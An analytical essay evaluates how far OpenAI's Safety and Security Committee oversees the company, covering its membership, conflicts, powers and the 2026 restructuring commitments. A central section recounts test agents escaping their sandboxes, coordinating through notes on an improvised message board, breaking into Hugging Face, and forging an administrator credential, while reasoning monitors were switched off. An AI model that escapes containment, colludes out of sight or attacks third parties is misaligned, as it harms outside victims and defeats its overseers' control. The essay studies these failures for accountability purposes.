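OpenAI set up the committee in 2024 with Sam Altman, its chief executive, as a member. After a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, the committee became an "independent Board oversight committee", as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced on 16 September. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

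A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. They agreed in late October 2025, in return for 20 commitments. The ones that matter most for the committee come from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and from Not For Private Gain, the coalition critical of the restructuring:

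- The committee stays part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not join the company's board, but may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the safety information that directors get.
- The company must give the nonprofit staff and resources at no cost.
- Within a year, a second nonprofit director must also stay off the company's board.
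- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI had given the committee those powers voluntarily and could have taken them back. If OpenAI takes them back now, the attorneys general can act.

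### Does it exist, and who sits on it?

The evidence that the committee exists is strong. Two states made the committee a condition of a deal OpenAI wanted, and the committee's chair has testified under oath about its work.

The evidence on membership is nearly as good. Kolter has spoken publicly as chair, and Paul Christiano announced in his own statement that he was joining on 9 September 2026. For D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's 2024 announcement. O'Brien still counted four members in November 2025, so with Christiano there are probably five now, if nobody has left.

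If so, the committee is less independent of the company than its place in the nonprofit suggests. Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so three of the committee's five members do. Those three have to judge releases for the nonprofit and may also have to answer for the company's revenue. The agreements require only the chair to stay off the company's board, and nothing public shows whether three members could outvote the other two.

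Members may have other conflicts. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists D'Angelo among the people at OpenAI who owned shares in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreements. A chip supplier benefits when OpenAI grows quickly. An outsider would want to know whether D'Angelo recused himself from decisions about that contract, and whether the committee has a rule for such cases.

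The nonprofit also gains from growth, because it will receive extra shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The members would not receive the money themselves, but the nonprofit they serve could lose money from a delay.

Christiano's appointment fulfilled the commitment to a second nonprofit-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and says the timing looks like a public relations move, because OpenAI was being criticized over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less critical. In his statement, Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry,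 "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, so he can probably tell when a safety briefing leaves something out. If he resigned in protest, the press would cover it prominently.

### Does it meet?

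There is moderate evidence that the committee meets. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the o1 model's safety tests and launch criteria. In July 2026 the company wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee. Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, is better evidence than either statement. He described asking for more data on many occasions before a "final review", which suggests that the committee does meet.

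However, no meeting dates, agendas or attendance lists are public. Outsiders can't tell whether a briefing is a three-hour meeting or an email. They also can't tell whether all the members take part or Kolter does most of the work. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold meeting dates, though it may be a good reason to withhold what members said.

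### Is it informed?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best available test of this question. In mid-2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers without internet access), but they could install software through an internal store called Artifactory, and they used it to get out of the sandboxes.

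Some of the 898 tasks had probably never been solvable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks left one another notes in Artifactory, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. Not For Private Gain counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 that took part in the attack.

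OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives enough dates to show when someone could have warned the committee:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, helped by notes on an improvised message board | Around this time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
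| 5 July | Investigators find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders, who take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The report doesn't name who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI has not yet connected it to its own models |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, then to Hugging Face | Security staff |

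OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier events.

The committee probably had not heard about the message board. On-call staff identified it on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know it existed. If those leaders hadn't heard after a week, the committee's part-time directors are unlikely to have heard either. The leaders did know about the compromise of Artifactory, and they had two days to tell Kolter before the tests resumed.

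It is less clear whether they should have told him. Directors can't approve every test restart, and on 5 July the event may have looked like an ordinary security problem that engineers had fixed. The committee can be judged more fairly on whether it had made sure OpenAI had rules on when staff must stop a run and whom they must tell. In its August account, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, "who can stop a run" and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules were inadequate.

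The committee may also have missed the model that did most of the damage, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In 2024 OpenAI promised to brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and those briefings could have left the prototype out. But under the agreements the committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and OpenAI had also promised it regular reports on future models.

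It would have been especially useful for the members to know that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software read the models' written reasoning and raised an alarm at signs of trouble. OpenAI now estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A director who asked which activities the monitoring didn't cover would have found the gap without knowing anything about Artifactory.

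If OpenAI's statements are accurate, the committee received more information after the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was briefing the members on its new security controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group.

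The August summary of the findings does not mention the committee. OpenAI also did not publish the part of its inquiry most likely to reveal the committee's role, which covers how the company responds to such incidents. The technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its response separately. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine that response at all. A committee that oversees OpenAI's review is partly reviewing itself, since one question is whether its own supervision was good enough.

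Kolter could clear up some of this. He had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views, according to a TechCrunch report carried by InternetUA.

Overall, the evidence that the committee is well informed is weak. For the weeks before the attack, it points the other way.

### Who does the committee's homework?

Committee members with other jobs need staff to read the test results, notice what is missing and chase up answers. The nonprofit has no visible staff for this, as Not For Private Gain points out. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. OpenAI's account of the nonprofit's plans lists four areas for at least $1 billion of spending over a year (life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes), and supervising the company is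 not among them.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten what the nonprofit is for. That may be too harsh, because the question was about research, and the committee doesn't need its own research staff.

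OpenAI could also reasonably reply that most board committees are made up of part-time directors who depend on the company's staff. The agreements give the nonprofit access to OpenAI's staff, and the company promised in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from its safety and security teams. But a large public company's audit committee also has an outside auditor who reports to it directly. The Safety and Security Committee has no known equivalent, so it has to learn about management's failures mostly from management.

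### Does it decide?

The evidence here is moderate, and most of it comes from two pages of the trial transcript. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said the committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions. In an interview with O'Brien six months earlier, he had refused to say whether anything of the kind had happened.

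In the invented Release Council example, sworn evidence of a delay was ten times as likely from a working council as from a sham. Kolter's testimony deserves somewhat less weight. He was describing his own committee in a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit still had some control. Outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether the models would have been late anyway. They also don't know how many releases the committee has reviewed, so they can't calculate a rate from the two requests. Still, he was under oath, and OpenAI's staff would know if the two requests had never happened.

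It is also unclear what kind of decision the committee makes. Sources describe its power in three ways:

- Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leadership decides, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions", as OpenAI puts it.
- Under the agreements of October 2025, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release.
- Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right of approval, and TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases.

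The difference affects what an auditor should expect to find. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval for every release, there should be a dated approval for each one, and a missing approval is a violation. If the committee can only object, its silence counts as consent, and an auditor who finds no record can't tell whether the committee accepted the release or never heard about it.

Astra would be a good release to trace. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the first customers had it two days later. The company had planned to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model became this capable, because the existing version had no specific safeguards for the critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, it hadn't made the update. The committee would therefore have had to judge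 Astra's safeguards without a finished standard.

The members would also have needed to know about a related model's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal model from the same family as Astra had found a signing key left behind by other agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The incident occurred in a separate test from the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's assurance in July that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face may therefore be correct, but it does not cover this incident. The committee's file on Astra should show whether the members learned of it.

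### Does OpenAI follow its decisions?

There is only weak evidence that OpenAI follows the committee's decisions. Kolter testified that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. This could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that caused little disruption. If the committee approved a model's release on condition that engineers add a safeguard, nobody outside the company can check whether they added it.

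The slowdown after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that the committee functions. OpenAI accepted tighter controls that delayed its research, but said it was "briefing" the committee on them, which suggests that management chose the controls and then explained them. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after writing that the run was still on hold. TNW had asked in August whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or leave others to discover it. For this committee, who approves the end of a pause matters as much, and OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart.

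### Two assessments by critics

Not For Private Gain assessed all 20 commitments in September 2026. The most common rating after almost a year was "presumed compliant", given to eight commitments, which meant that it assumed compliance because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated five as compliant, three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain, and said it was too early to judge the other two.

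The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in November and is shorter and angrier.

| Subject | Not For Private Gain | *OpenAI Report Card* |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Formal powers intact; unclear whether it uses them | Met the minimum requirements "but not the intent" |
| Committee's power to halt releases | Compliant, because of Kolter's testimony | The committee "technically exists on paper" |
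| Staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful, citing the coalition |
| Second nonprofit-only director | Not yet appointed, with time remaining | Appointed, at the last minute |
| Putting the mission first on safety | Potentially noncompliant, because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents | OpenAI has dismantled safety teams |

Both come from opponents of the restructuring. OpenAI served a subpoena on one of the coalition's five signatories, Nathan Calvin of Encode, at his home while the company was preparing its defence against Musk. But the coalition's criticisms are easier to believe because Calvin had called himself "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in 2025, and because the coalition gives OpenAI credit where it found evidence.

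The *OpenAI Report Card* is less careful. Its phrase "on paper" is hard to reconcile with sworn testimony about two requests for delay. It says the Preparedness team ended "right before" the Hugging Face incident, but the disputed report that the team ended gives a date in late July, after the attack. The doubts in it about the committee's resources come from the coalition, so the two assessments shouldn't count as separate findings on that point.

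OpenAI says that the committee was overseeing the review of an incident that "should never have occurred", and that the company has since tightened its security, monitoring and alignment training. It admits that it should have responded faster to early signals. Its account is unusually frank about what went wrong among its engineers but contains almost nothing about its directors.

### The missing annual report

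OpenAI could have answered many of these questions in its first annual report on the mission. The report was not public in early September 2026 and does not seem to have appeared since. The first anniversary of the restructuring was 28 October, so the report looks overdue unless OpenAI is counting the year from a later date.

Even if the report had been on time, it might not have mentioned the committee, because the commitment is to show progress toward the mission and OpenAI could fill the report with its charitable grants. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover eight topics. Several directly concern the committee, including what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers, what resources it has, and how it learned of the incidents before the attack. The coalition also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with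 the Pentagon.

The attorneys general don't have to wait for the report. Senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Oddly, this commitment doesn't name the Safety and Security Committee. California's attorney general is also investigating the Hugging Face attack and could ask for the safety committee's papers.

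### Documents that would settle the open questions

| Document | Who has it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit board's written consent defining the committee's authority, apparently from September 2024 | OpenAI | Voting rules, and which decisions must go to the committee |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right | OpenAI | Whether a release needs the committee's approval or only its silence |
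| The Support and Services Agreement | OpenAI | What staff and money the committee can call on |
| A list of meetings and reviews, with dates and outcomes | The committee | How often it meets, and which two models it asked to delay |
| Everything management sent the committee from 26 May to 21 July 2026 | The committee and OpenAI | What it knew before the attack |
| The committee's file on Astra | The committee and OpenAI | Whether it approved the release, when, and after reading what |
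| The full transcript of Kolter's testimony | The court | Whether lawyers pressed him on dates and models |

OpenAI could publish the first three almost at once, because a description of a committee's powers would not help anyone attack a computer or build a weapon. It might have to black out some commercial terms. The list of meetings would need only one line per entry.

The messages from before the attack would be the most revealing item in the table, but they are more sensitive, and an auditor or the attorney general may have to read them in private. If management reported the Artifactory compromise to Kolter on 5 July, the committee had a chance to ask why the tests were restarting. If the first message about it is dated 20 July, the committee had only the information that the public got a day later.
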